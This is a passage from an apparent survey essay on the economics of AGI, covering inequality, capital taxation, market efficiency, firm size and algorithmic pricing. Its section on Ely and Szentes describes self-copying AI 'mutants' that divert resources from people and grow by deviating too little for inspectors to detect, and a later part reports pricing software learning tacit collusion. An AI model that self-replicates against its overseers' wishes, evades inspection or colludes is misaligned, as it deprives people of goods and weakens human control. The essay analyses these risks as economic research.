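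Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, thinks this is too pessimistic. He argues that over ten years, much of the adjustment would come from accountants retiring and young people training as nurses instead, so neither group would need to be unemployed. Governments could also help workers by taxing wages less and consumption more, since owners of capital would pay a growing part of a consumption tax. He also notes that governments have made large payments before. American unemployment benefits reached about 2.5% of GDP in 2020, and Britain paid slaveowners roughly 5% of GDP when it abolished slavery.

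Retirement and training would help over a decade, but do little for a shock that arrives between 2027 and 2030. The precedents are weaker because both were temporary, whereas displaced workers would need support every year. The British money also went to rich property owners with strong support in Parliament, while the slaves received nothing. The British case is good evidence that a state can find 5% of GDP, but poor evidence that it will do so for people with little political influence.

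### How ownership could concentrate over generations

Tabarrok asks whether workers would be worse off with AI than without it. In their December 2025 essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel ask who would end up owning the economy, and their answer is much bleaker. They start from the French economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was wrong about the past but will be right once machines can do all work.

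In their view, he was wrong about the past because capital and labour complement each other. A worker has little use for a third hammer. When the rich accumulate more hammers, each hammer earns less, and the workers who can use them become more valuable. Saving by the rich therefore lowers the return on capital and raises wages, which limits how far inequality can grow.

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily firms can replace workers with machines. If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of machines and firms respond by using 20% more machines per worker, the elasticity is 2. Extra capital increases capital's share of income when the elasticity is above 1 and reduces it when the elasticity is below 1. The table starts from a capital share of 40%.

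| Elasticity of substitution | Capital share if capital per worker doubles | Capital share if it grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 6% |
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 49% | 68% |
| Infinite (machines replace people one for one) | 57% | 87% |

Most estimates for today's economy are below 1. A review that Trammell and Patel cite covers 2,419 estimates from 77 studies and finds this result very robust for the United States.

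Full automation would change the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor. Here, full automation means that capital is abundant and machines can make every good or a close substitute for it. Robots would not need human workers to operate them, so they would stay useful as their number grew. Their owners could keep accumulating them without greatly reducing the return, and nearly all income would eventually go to capital.

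From then on, incomes depend on what people own, and ownership is far more unequal than pay. The usual measure of inequality is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States, it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, the Gini coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75. The highest recorded for income in any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

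People hold different mixes of assets. About half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is in housing, and an ordinary house contributes nothing to building robots or running data centres. Company shares would give their owners a much more direct claim on the profits. The richest 1% of households own 54% of publicly traded shares, the next 9% own 39%, and the poorer half of the country owns 1%.

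The gap would then widen, because the rich start with more and also earn higher returns. Some of the fastest-growing companies are private, and only founders, early employees and large investors can buy into them. Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% today. Trammell and Patel attribute this to the growing value of technology that outsiders find hard to assess. Unlike small savers, large funds can afford to investigate such companies before investing.

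Two hypothetical households each own $100,000, have no wages and reinvest everything they earn. One buys an index fund that returns 5% a year. The other can invest in private firms and earns 8%.

| Years | Household earning 5% | Household earning 8% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100,000 | $100,000 | 1 |
| 30 | $432,000 | $1,006,000 | 2.3 |
| 60 | $1,868,000 | $10,126,000 | 5.4 |
| 90 | $8,073,000 | $101,892,000 | 12.6 |

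Over three generations, a difference of three percentage points in annual return produces a twelvefold gap in wealth and about a twentyfold gap in yearly income. Differences in saving also compound. If the first household spends half its return every year, it has $923,000 after 90 years, and the second household is 110 times as rich.

Both households do become richer in absolute terms, so this doesn't contradict Tabarrok. But unlike in today's economy, neither can catch up by working. Today, the children of a family with no savings can earn a salary and invest part of it, and a clever founder can overtake an old fortune. Trammell and Patel expect both routes to close once AI does the work and starts the companies. A family that spent its capital would then have no way to earn it back.

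The weakest assumption in this argument is that the rich would keep earning higher returns. Trammell and Patel acknowledge that AI could help small savers pool their money or value private companies, and that everyone might have access to excellent investment advice. Equal returns would slow the divergence in wealth, but differences in saving would still drive it, and the initial inequality would remain.

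### Would labour's share really fall to zero?

Brian Albrecht, an economist who writes the newsletter *Economic Forces*, accepts that AI could greatly raise capital's share, but argues in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) that raising it to 100% would take extreme conditions.

One way to get there is for machines to be perfect substitutes for people, with an infinite elasticity of substitution. Albrecht regards this as a long way from an elasticity merely above 1. Perfect substitution is far from today's economy, but it holds in Restrepo's model of AGI. Albrecht says perfect substitution would make labour worthless, but in Restrepo's model labour keeps some value and its share shrinks only as compute grows.

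Albrecht's argument is stronger on whether capital would keep growing. People invest in a machine only if it earns enough to cover its loss of value and to reward them for waiting. He suggests that AI hardware might lose 30% of its value a year, mostly because better models replace it, and that savers want about 3% on top. For capital to keep growing, a machine that costs $100 would then have to earn more than $33 a year, however many machines already existed. If a shortage of land, energy or anything else pushed the return below that level, capital would stop growing, and its share might settle at 70% or 80%.

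The 33% hurdle is easier to meet than it looks. A chip that loses value because a better one has come out still computes as fast as before, and next year the same savings buy more computing. The number of machines can therefore keep growing even while each loses value quickly. Robot factories that could build their own equivalent within a year would also return far more than 33%. Nobody knows whether returns would stay that high once land and energy became scarce, so Albrecht is right that easy substitution alone does not imply a labour share of zero.

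The level at which capital's share of national income stops rising matters less for inequality than it seems. If it stopped at 70% and capital income were distributed like today's stock ownership, the poorer half of Americans would receive 0.7% of national income from capital. The rest of their income would come from their part of the 30% that went to wages.

In a March 2026 Forethought essay on human services, Trammell similarly argues that a labour share that settled below 5%, or that went mainly to a few star entertainers, would concentrate wealth and influence almost as much as a share of zero. He also gives a reason to think that capital would keep its value as it became plentiful. Armies, lawyers and advertisers try to outdo their rivals, so each side wants more equipment whenever the other gets more. Rich people may also compete over wealth itself. In principle, two people racing to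 be the richest could drive capital's share towards 100% if machines could build more machines without human help.

### Who would pay a tax on capital

Trammell and Patel conclude that only a steep, worldwide tax on capital could stop inequality from becoming extreme. Albrecht replies that workers would end up paying it.

His reasoning is standard in economics. Suppose savers will not invest for less than 4% after tax, and governments take half of all capital income. Investors then need 8% before tax, so they stop building any machine that would earn between 4% and 8%. Workers have fewer machines to work with, produce less and earn lower wages, while the owners still receive their 4%. The easier it is to replace people with machines, the more sharply firms cut back on machines when machines cost more. Applying the tax everywhere would stop owners from avoiding it by moving their capital abroad,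 but they could still spend their money instead of investing it.

This objection is serious for as long as workers need machines to be productive, which could be decades. It is much weaker after full automation. In Restrepo's model, wages then no longer depend on the amount of compute, so a smaller stock of machines would not reduce them. The objection also does not account for what governments do with the tax revenue. If wages were only 5% of national income, workers could gain far more from a share of that revenue than they could lose in pay.

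Trammell and Patel concede that the tax would do more economic harm than it would today, because less saving means permanently slower growth when growth comes from machines building machines. They would accept slower growth to keep wealth widely spread. In a note added in January 2026, they point out that a flat tax on consumption, paid back equally to everyone, would not discourage saving but would not stop ownership from concentrating either.

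### Countries that own little AI capital

All these calculations assume that the winners and losers live under the same government. For the past 75 years or so, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, because they had many workers who were not yet very productive. They could import existing machines and methods, and output per worker rose quickly. A country with one twentieth of the income of the rich world catches up in 78 years if it grows by 6% a year while the rich countries grow by 2%.

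Trammell and Patel, drawing on earlier work by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, expect full automation to slow or end this process. If a robot can do the same work anywhere, an investor gains nothing from putting it next to cheap labour. Suppose one country has $200,000 of capital per person, another has $10,000, and capital earns 20% a year in both. Capital income per person is then $40,000 in the first country and $2,000 in the second. If people in both countries save the same fraction of that income, the first stays twenty times as rich as the second indefinitely.

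Natural resources would help some countries. American companies, for example, are building data centres in the Gulf states because of the oil there. But the owners of natural resources receive only about 5% of the world's income, so even if poor countries owned all of them, they would not get much closer to the rich ones. Poor countries often do not own even the resources in their own territory, and foreigners hold about half of South Africa's. Similarly, a country that hosts a data centre may get some construction work and tax revenue while the profits go to shareholders abroad.

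The damage could start well before full automation. If AI can do office work before robots can do manual work, as in Anthropic's scenarios, countries that export office work, such as the Philippines with its call centres, would suffer first. Bangladesh, which earns most of its export income from clothing, would be affected later.

Poor countries would also gain as customers. A village with no doctor benefits from cheap medical advice whoever owns the model, and people can become better off even as their country falls further behind richer ones. But these benefits may be unequal too. In a report on how people use its model Claude, Anthropic found that the education level of users' requests closely matches that of the answers, and suggests that better-educated countries may get more out of AI even if every country adopts it at the same rate.

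The government of a rich country can at least tax the owners of AI there and pay the workers they displace, but the government of Bangladesh cannot tax shareholders in California. If Bangladesh's garment factories closed, its government would have to fund compensation from an economy that had just lost its main export, however much output had grown elsewhere.

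## Would prices still guide production towards what people want?

Calculations of who would gain from AGI usually assume that markets would still organise production well. The main theoretical reason to expect this is the two welfare theorems, which Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu established in the early 1950s.

The first welfare theorem gives conditions under which competitive markets reach a Pareto efficient outcome, meaning that no rearrangement of production could make one person better off without making someone else worse off.

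To prove this, suppose a planner could make Ann better off and leave nobody worse off. Ann's new basket of goods must cost more than she can afford at market prices, or she would already have bought it. Everyone else's new basket must cost at least as much as the old one, or they could have bought something better with the money left over. So the new baskets together cost more than the old ones. But firms already produce the most valuable output they can at those prices, so the economy cannot supply the new baskets.

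An efficient outcome can still be terrible. The island where 1,000 people own all the machines may waste nothing while the other 9,000 lose half their income. According to the second welfare theorem, a government can reach any efficient outcome by reassigning initial wealth and then letting people trade, provided that production has no large economies of scale. So the islanders could in principle make up the loss by sharing out the machines, without replacing the market with a planner.

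### What the theorems assume about who trades

The textbook conditions are mostly about markets. For instance, everything people care about must have a price, and no buyer or seller may be large enough to affect prices. *Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) identifies further assumptions about the traders: the person who chooses is also the person whose welfare is at stake, people's wants exist before anyone tries to sell them anything, and machines are only tools. Perrier restates the first theorem for an economy with AI agents, under seven conditions. The right-hand column gives an example of how each might fail.

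| Condition | How AGI could break it |
|---|---|
| Society has settled whose welfare counts | People disagree about whether some AI systems have interests of their own |
| Every right that affects welfare has a price, an owner or legal protection | People lose the practical ability to choose for themselves |
| An agent wants what its user wants, or something corrects the difference | The agent has learned only a rough version of the user's wishes |
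| Nobody can change another person's beliefs or wants without paying for it or answering to a regulator | An AI service shapes its users' tastes to suit the seller |
| Buyers can check quality, origin and liability | Fakes become impossible to tell from genuine goods |
| Everyone takes prices as given | Pricing algorithms learn to collude |
| People always want a little more of something | The owners of capital have all they could want |

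The proof above still works under these conditions, applied to a longer list of goods. The result is true almost by construction, because the condition on agents requires them to choose what their users would have chosen, so it is more useful as a checklist of conditions than as a discovery. Perrier accepts that most violations of these conditions are familiar market failures, and that the ordinary theorem applies as long as AI systems remain tools, but argues that AGI would make the failures far more common because agents would be cheap and firms could engineer people's preferences.

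### Agents that misread what people want

AI agents that shop for people would bring real markets closer to the theorems in one way, because they can compare every offer with almost no effort, which few human shoppers have the patience to do. But Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out in *An Economy of AI Agents* that the agents would also make mistakes, because people can't specify in advance what they would choose in every situation.

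A single mistake gives one household the wrong basket of goods, but many mistakes together can also move prices so that they no longer reflect what people want. According to Hadfield and Koh, this won't happen if each buyer is small relative to the market and the errors are independent of one another and average to zero.

Suppose 1,000 households each spend $100 a week on food and would like to spend $60 on fresh food and $40 on packaged food. Producers supply 10,000 units of each. Every household then hands its shopping to an agent that typically misjudges the split by $20.

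| Who shops | Total spent on fresh food | Price of fresh food | Price of packaged food |
|---|---|---|---|
| The households themselves | $60,000 | $6.00 | $4.00 |
| 1,000 agents with independent errors | $60,000, give or take $630 | $6.00, give or take 6 cents | $4.00, give or take 6 cents |
| 1,000 agents sharing one model biased towards packaged food | $40,000 | $4.00 | $6.00 |

Independent errors still leave individual households with the wrong food, but they cancel out in total demand, so producers keep making roughly what people want. With the shared model, packaged food becomes more profitable than fresh food, so producers make more of it and less fresh food, although every household wants the reverse. Even someone who still shops in person will find less fresh food on sale.

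Each buyer is tiny in all three cases, so small size does not protect against a shared bias. The number of different models matters more than the number of buyers. If the 1,000 households used five models, each with its own independent bias of about $20, average spending on fresh food would typically be wrong by about $9 per household (20 ÷ √5). With 1,000 separate models, the typical error would be 63 cents. If only a handful of developers supplied AI agents, the error would be much closer to $9.

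Better agents would reduce the harm. Perrier derives a limit on how much a household can lose at given prices. If its agent never misjudges the value of an affordable basket by more than $5, the household loses at most $10, because the agent might overrate the basket it picks by $5 and underrate the best one by $5. Households would also notice within a week if their agent bought the wrong food, and would change its settings, but they might take decades to notice a bias in how agents choose pensions or insurance.

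Human shoppers are an imperfect benchmark too, since advertising and fashion bias millions of them in the same direction. Hadfield and Koh cite a model in which agents' errors lower a seller's prices enough to leave consumers better off. They also cite a model by Liang in which AI "clones" search for partners on people's behalf. When a good match depends on many characteristics, small errors in the clones worsen the matches so much that people do better by meeting just two candidates in person. So agents look most reliable for buying standard goods with few features and least reliable for making personal choices.

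An accurate agent is little help if a seller has shaped what the user wants. In one of Perrier's examples, an AI company sells a cheap service and also alters its customers' preferences. The customers buy what they now want at a low price, and no price reflects how the company has changed their judgement. Advertisers have always tried to do this, but an AI that talks to each customer could be much better at it.

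Fakes cause a different problem because they can drive genuine products out of a market. Suppose a genuine product is worth $100 to buyers and a fake is worth $20. If half the products are fake and nobody can tell which, buyers will pay at most $60, the average value. Makers of the genuine product who need $70 to cover their costs then leave the market, and only fakes remain. The economist George Akerlof described this mechanism in 1970, using the example of used cars. AGI could cause the same problem in any market where buyers rely on documents, reviews or certificates that an AI can forge.

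### AI that makes more AI

Prices could also fail when machines produce other machines. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models an economy that runs on machines and a fixed supply of electricity. People own the firms and the electricity and decide how much power each machine gets. Each machine's software determines how much of the machine's output goes into new machines and how much into goods for people. Each machine copies its software onto every machine it makes.

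Machines wear out after one round of production. A normal machine makes one replacement and uses the rest of its power to make consumer goods. A "mutant", which might arise from a small copying error, makes more than one copy of itself before it makes consumer goods.

Suppose there are 1,000 units of electricity, and a machine that receives *e* units produces 4*e* ÷ (1 + *e*) units of output.

| | Only sound machines | Only machines that copy themselves |
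|---|---|---|
| Number of machines | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Electricity per machine | 1 | ⅓ |
| Output per machine | 2 | 1 |
| New machines made by each | 1 | 1 |
| Total consumer goods | 1,000 | 0 |

The left-hand column is the best that people can do in this economy. Suppose one mutant appears that makes 1.1 copies of itself and 0.9 units of consumer goods. If it gets as much electricity as the others, it has about 11 descendants after 25 generations, while each unmutated machine still has one. Mutants that copy themselves even faster then displace the first mutant's descendants. The process stops only at the right-hand column, where all the electricity goes to machines that make machines, and people consume nothing.

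Markets prevent mutants from spreading if AI is fully transparent, which in the model means that buyers can identify every machine's software exactly and pay a different price for each type. A mutant's copies can then be worthless, in which case the firm that owns the mutant gains nothing from powering it.

If buyers cannot tell the machines apart at all, zero consumption is the only stable outcome. Ely and Szentes find that this remains true even if buyers can inspect the machines almost perfectly.

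Suppose inspectors measure how many copies each machine makes, with an error of up to 0.1 in either direction, and small errors are more common than large ones. They destroy all the copies whenever the reading is too high for a sound machine.

| Copies made by the mutant | Chance of detection | Growth per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 12.5% | −8.1% |
| 1.01 | 0.5% | +0.5% |
| 1.001 | 0.005% | +0.1% |

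Halving a mutant's extra copying halves its advantage but cuts its chance of detection by three quarters, so a mutant with a small enough deviation will grow however good the inspectors are.

This result depends heavily on assumptions such as the pattern of inspection errors. If errors of every size up to 0.1 are equally likely, inspectors catch the 1.01 mutant 5% of the time, and it dies out. The result also describes where the economy eventually ends up, not how soon it gets there. If inspection errors never exceed 0.01, the fastest-growing mutant in this example needs about 92,000 generations to multiply a hundredfold, so people would have plenty of time to notice that consumer goods were disappearing.

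They could do nothing about it in the model, which assumes that they cannot rewrite the software. This is its least realistic assumption. Developers today install an AI system from a master file and can check that every copy matches it, so an error in one copy does not pass to the next. The model would be more relevant if AI systems trained their own successors with little supervision.

Tyler Cowen suggested other changes in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a Marginal Revolution post on an earlier draft. Rising costs could slow the mutants down, owners could offer machines better incentives than the threat of destruction, and mutants might multiply at the expense of other machines instead of people. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich (2024) compare the development of AI to the domestication of animals. Breeders select for obedience, and customers choosing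 between AI products may do the same, even in a ruthless market. Boudry and Friederich agree that AI systems that reproduced without human supervision could be a grave danger.

The model assumes, in humans' favour, that they can unplug any machine and that no machine resists. The failure comes entirely from what buyers cannot observe. Prices alone might not keep AI systems producing for humans, so people would need to control how the systems are copied.

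### The 2026 debate about missing buyers

A more popular argument is that workers are also customers, so an economy that stopped paying wages would have nobody to sell to. It reached a wide audience on 22 February 2026 through *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE CRISIS* (2026), which the investment research firm Citrini Research developed with the AI entrepreneur Alap Shah. The piece is written as a memo from June 2028, when American unemployment has reached 10.2% and share prices have fallen by 38%. In its scenario, companies replace office workers with AI, the workers cut their spending, and companies respond to weak sales by buying more AI, in a loop with "no natural brake".

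Citrini presented this as a scenario, not a prediction, but investors took it seriously. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the scenario contributed to that week's fall in the market.

Several economists rejected Citrini's scenario within days. Albrecht (2026), in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, criticised "Ghost GDP", Citrini's name for output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates. Albrecht argued that if a data centre does the work of 10,000 people, somebody receives the revenue and spends or saves it, and savings finance investment. Citrini's scenario itself includes enormous spending on data centres. Albrecht also thinks there is a brake, because when supply rises, prices fall and people buy more.

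Cowen made a similar case in *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (Marginal Revolution, 2026). He argued that AI companies could not earn billions unless customers could afford what AI produced. Falling prices would also make people's savings worth more, and the central bank could still add money to the economy.

The trading firm Citadel Securities (2026) listed what a lasting slump would require: much faster adoption, almost complete replacement of workers, no response from governments, few opportunities to invest, and no limit on computing capacity. It noted that job advertisements for software engineers had risen by 11% in a year. This rise is evidence against a slump in early 2026, but we can infer little from it about what AGI would do.

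The accounting argument rules out Ghost GDP, but not a slump. Spending equals income at every level of output, however low, and the two were equal throughout the Great Depression. Citrini's mistake was to combine booming output with collapsing demand. If output also fell, the scenario would be consistent with the accounts.

Falling prices can also make matters worse. If prices and wages fall by 30%, a $300,000 mortgage becomes as hard to repay as one of about $430,000 was before. Cowen's point about savings doesn't apply to people who have debts instead.

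### When a slump could happen

Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, works out how large such a slump could be. In his model, firms produce only what they can sell, and output is

Y = baseline spending ÷ (1 − the fraction of extra income that people spend)

Suppose that before AGI, labour receives 60% of income. Workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and owners spend 20 cents, so the average, weighted by income share, is 62 cents. With baseline spending of 38, output is 38 ÷ (1 − 0.62) = 100. AGI then cuts labour's share to 5%, which lowers the average to 23.5 cents. Cheaper goods raise baseline spending only to 40, because people already have most of what they want. Output falls to 40 ÷ (1 − 0.235), or about 52, although the economy could produce far more than before.

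This version leaves out investment. When Imas adds it, he finds that investment would have to rise from 15% of output to more than 50% to prevent a slump, and interest rates might not be able to fall far enough to raise it that much. He still thinks AGI probably would not shrink the economy, because that would require almost complete automation, owners with nothing left to buy, and governments that did nothing, all at the same time. He considers slower growth from weak demand more likely.

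Machines that could do any job would make investment so profitable that a country might invest half of its output, which sounds impossible today. A slump is therefore more likely with mediocre AI, which replaces many workers without creating much worth investing in.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) explains why companies might cause a slump they could see coming. Suppose ten firms in an industry pay workers $100 per task. Workers spend half their income on the industry's product, and those who lose their jobs replace 30% of their wages from other sources. Automating a task then reduces workers' income by $70 and the industry's sales by $35, but the firm that automates it loses only a tenth of those sales, or $3.50.

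| Cost of AI per task | Saving per task | Gain if one firm automates alone | Gain to each firm if all ten automate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80 | $20 | $16.50 | −$15 |
| $30 | $70 | $66.50 | $35 |

At $80, every firm has a reason to automate, but they all end up worse off. A firm that held back would still lose sales when its rivals laid off their workers. At $30, firms gain even when they all automate, though they may still automate more than is best for them as a group. This too suggests that mediocre AI carries the greater risk of a slump.

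The amount of excess automation in the model depends on where the profits go. In the basic version, owners spend nothing on the industry's product. That can be true of a single industry, but its owners buy other things, so its lost sales may be another industry's gain. When Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas let some of the profits return as spending, the excess automation shrinks. The basic model also has no central bank to cut interest rates. It fixes in advance how much of their lost wages workers recover through new jobs or government payments, so governments cannot increase their help as a slump develops.

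A financial crisis is a more plausible cause of a slump. Smith (2026) sees two vaguely plausible ways Citrini's crash could happen, one of them a financial crisis caused by failing business models, but he thinks neither is likely. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, argues that rising share prices have supported American spending more than investment in AI has, and that both are fragile. But share prices could also fall because AI had disappointed investors, so a crash would not by itself show that AI had put too many customers out of work.

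### Who would do the spending in the long run

A slump ends once prices, investment and policy have adjusted. After that, an economy with little wage income can still have plenty of buyers, but they would be different people. On the island where 1,000 people own all the capital, the other 9,000 people's share of income falls from 54% before AGI to 18% in the version where wages fall. Firms then make fewer family cars and more of whatever the owners want, including new machines. Prices still guide production, but most people have much less influence over it.

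Prices could stop guiding production towards what people want if the machines' owners already had everything they wanted. Imas describes an island with 100 workers and 10 owners, each of whom wants only 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day. After full automation, the workers earn nothing and the owners buy 200 items a day, while machines that could produce 10,000 stand idle. This is wasteful even by the narrow standard of the first welfare theorem, because the machines could feed the workers at almost no cost to the owners.

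The same idleness makes the outcome hard to sustain. An owner with a spare machine loses almost nothing by renting it out cheaply, and the workers could offer haircuts or songs in return. Imas also doubts that rich people would stop wanting new things. The price of artificial light has fallen by a factor of 40,000 since 1800. People did not buy 40,000 times as much light, but spent the money on other things, such as air conditioning and foreign travel.

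The economy could also shrink for the opposite reason, too little saving. Imas discusses *Robots Are Us*, a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues in which young workers' savings pay for the next generation's machines. As software accumulates, wages fall, workers save less, and the stock of machines shrinks. In one simulation, national income rises by 7.8%, then falls to 4.2% below its starting level. With a higher saving rate, people are permanently better off. The outcome depends on who receives the income. If rich owners save as heavily as Trammell and Patel expect, a shortage of capital is unlikely.

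Finally, AI-run companies could do much of the spending. They could sell services to one another and spend the proceeds on chips and electricity. Output would grow quickly and all of it would be sold, even if people consumed no more than before. This is ordinary investment if the shareholders plan to consume the returns later. If the companies reinvested everything forever, people would gain as little as they do from Ely and Szentes' self-copying machines, unless governments taxed what AGI spends on itself.

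## Would competition survive, or would AGI favour giant firms and planning?

Cheap machine labour lowers prices only if firms have to compete for customers. AGI could weaken competition if it lets one firm run much more of the economy, or if separate firms' pricing software learns to keep prices high. The prospect of AGI has also revived an old argument that a planner could replace the market.

### Why firms stop growing

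In 1937 the British economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist if markets coordinate production well. He answered that using a market is costly, because a buyer has to find out prices, negotiate, write a contract and check that the seller keeps to it. A firm avoids these costs by employing people and telling them what to do, but managing them costs money too, and the cost rises as the firm grows. So a firm expands until managing one more activity would cost more than buying it from outside.

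Suppose a firm pays $20 on top of the price for each activity it buys from outside. Managing the first activity inside the firm costs $1, the second $2, and so on.

| | Cost of buying | Cost of managing the 20th activity | Activities inside the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AGI | $20 | $20 | 20 |
| AGI makes managing 90% cheaper | $20 | $2 | 200 |
| AGI makes buying 90% cheaper | $2 | $20 | 2 |
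| AGI makes both 90% cheaper | $2 | $2 | 20 |

AGI changes the size of firms only if it lowers one cost by more than the other.

Friedrich Hayek described another limit in his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. Much of the knowledge needed for production is about particular places and moments, such as which lorry is about to make a journey half empty. People often can't put such knowledge into words, so no central office could collect it all. Hayek was writing about national planning, but a company's head office has the same difficulty.

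### The case for much larger firms

Wei Dai (2019) argues in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* that coordination costs rise faster than the number of employees, partly because employees want different things. They hide mistakes and compete for promotion, and managers spend their time checking on them. If every worker were a copy of one AGI that shared the chief executive's goals, most of these costs would disappear. Judging by output alone, Wei Dai sees no reason why copies of one AGI should not run everything.

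This assumes that developers can give an AGI the goals they intend. Copies would also make the same mistakes, like the shopping agents with a common bias in the earlier example. A company staffed by one model could repeat an error in every department, and if it had no competitors, customers could not go elsewhere.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, address Hayek's argument with a model of a head office and two local managers, who might run the cafés of a small chain. If head office owns the cafés, it can coordinate them better. But a manager who owns her café has more reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes, because that knowledge still earns her money if she falls out with the chain. Central ownership is certain to be more efficient if

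λ > 1 + 3α

where λ is how many times more valuable a manager's effort becomes when head office coordinates the cafés, and α is the fraction of its uncoordinated value that she could earn alone. If α is 20%, coordination has to make her effort more than 1.6 times as valuable.

The formula applies only if head office can obtain what the manager knows. If it can't, local ownership is always better, which is Hayek's conclusion. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI is making this knowledge transferable, for instance by learning from sales records and transcripts of skilled workers.

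AI also lets head office handle more information. In a version of the model with 100 cafés and α still at 20%, coordination must make effort 12 times as valuable if head office can follow only ten cafés, but only 1.2 times as valuable if it can follow all 100.

Cheaper information can favour central control, and retailing offers precedents. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies used software at headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each one stocked. Between 1977 and 2007, single-shop retailers' share of American retail sales and employment fell from about half to a third. However, Walmart grew very large without ending competition in retailing.

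The model may even understate the case for centralisation under AGI. In the model, the main drawback of central ownership is that human managers make less effort, and this drawback disappears if AI runs the cafés as well.

### The case for more and smaller firms

AI agents could also make markets much cheaper to use. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues point out that the costs Coase described come from learning prices, negotiating, writing contracts and monitoring, and that agents might do all of this for very little money. An agent can request many quotes at once and negotiate for months, because it needs only compute to keep going. A firm could then buy services that it now provides for itself.

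Some of the savings might not last. If applying for a job takes no effort, employers receive too many applications to read. Sellers may also make their prices harder to compare. Many economists expected the internet to eliminate price differences between sellers, but it largely did not.

Avi Goldfarb, an economist at the University of Toronto, replies to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, published by the National Bureau of Economic Research. He argues that knowledge can also move away from head office. Staff at a franchise's headquarters know about marketing and supply chains, while the local owner often follows a manual. With AGI, the owner might be able to forecast demand and manage stock without the franchise. He also doubts that a model of one firm supports sweeping conclusions about planned economies.

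His example of coordination without central ownership is the online platform. Amazon's marketplace and Shopify provide payments and logistics to millions of small sellers, who still make their own business decisions. But the platform can still take much of the profit. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to offer customers shopping agents, which may steer customers towards products that suit the platform. They think platforms may also block agents that customers bring themselves.

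On balance, AGI seems likely to reduce the cost of managing work inside a firm by more than the cost of buying it from other firms. A firm can give all its copies of an AGI the same goals, but a buyer's agent and a seller's agent will still have opposing goals on price, even if bargaining costs little. The advantage of size should be greatest where activities depend closely on one another, as in a supply chain, and smallest where they don't, as with independent restaurants. That advantage also depends on who can get AGI, because size alone gives a firm less protection from competition if any newcomer can rent the same system. It depends on the law too, which will decide whether copies count as one firm's equipment or as separate parties.

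### Concentration among AI developers

Training a leading model is very expensive, while copying it costs almost nothing. Suppose training costs $10 billion and each task then costs 1 cent to run. The average cost per task is 2 cents for a developer that sells a trillion tasks and 11 cents for one that sells 100 billion. The larger developer can set a price that its rival cannot match without a loss. If two equally large developers compete until the price falls to 1 cent, neither recovers its training costs. Both effects favour a small number of survivors.

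Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, adds that developers can sell worldwide from a few locations, and that AI is an input to almost every other industry. The leading companies could therefore control much of the world's supply of cognitive work. In his worst case, governments give these companies favourable rules to compete with other countries, and the companies absorb large parts of other industries, such as energy and logistics. He considers this outcome unlikely but catastrophic, and says it depends on how easily rivals can catch up with the best models.

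So far, catching up has been fairly easy. Some developers, including Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, have published the weights (the trained numbers needed to run a model) for some of their models. The best of these open-weight models trail the leaders by months. A company that downloads one pays nothing for its training, so in the example above it could charge little more than 1 cent per task. The leading developer could then charge extra only for better quality.

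Open weights limit market power only while somebody keeps paying to train good models and giving them away. A lag of a few months could also matter more in future. If AI made research four times as fast, a model six months behind would be as far behind as one two years behind is today.

### How pricing software learns to keep prices high

Competition can fail even when several firms remain. Two sellers may both keep prices high because each expects a price cut to start a price war. Economists call this tacit collusion if the sellers never communicate.

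The two best-known experiments on AI and collusion used the same simulated market. In its basic version, two firms sell similar products that cost $1 to make. The competitive price is about $1.47, and a monopolist that owned both firms would charge about $1.93. The profits below follow from the experiments' demand formula.

| Price of firm A | Price of firm B | Profit of A | Profit of B |
|---|---|---|---|
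| $1.47 | $1.47 | $22 | $22 |
| $1.93 | $1.93 | $34 | $34 |
| $1.65 | $1.93 | $41 | $19 |

If both firms charge the monopoly price of $1.93, firm A can gain about $7 in one round by cutting its price to $1.65. But if firm B responds with the competitive price, A then loses about $12 in every round of the price war. A seller that cares about future profits will therefore not cut its price, and customers will keep paying the monopoly price.

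In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) tested Q-learning, a simple form of trial-and-error learning. Each firm's program estimates the long-run profit from every price it could charge, given recent prices. It usually picks the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another at random. It then updates the estimate for the price it chose based on the result.

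Across 1,000 sessions for each market setting, the programs typically settled on prices somewhat below the monopoly level but well above the competitive level. When one firm cut its price, the other punished it for a limited time, and both then gradually returned to the high price. Nobody had instructed the programs to collude, and they could not communicate. Collusion weakened with more firms but remained substantial with three or four.

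The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, so the result looked remote from real markets. They might also collude partly because they try too few prices. Hadfield and Koh cite research in which forcing such programs to experiment more moved their prices towards the competitive level.

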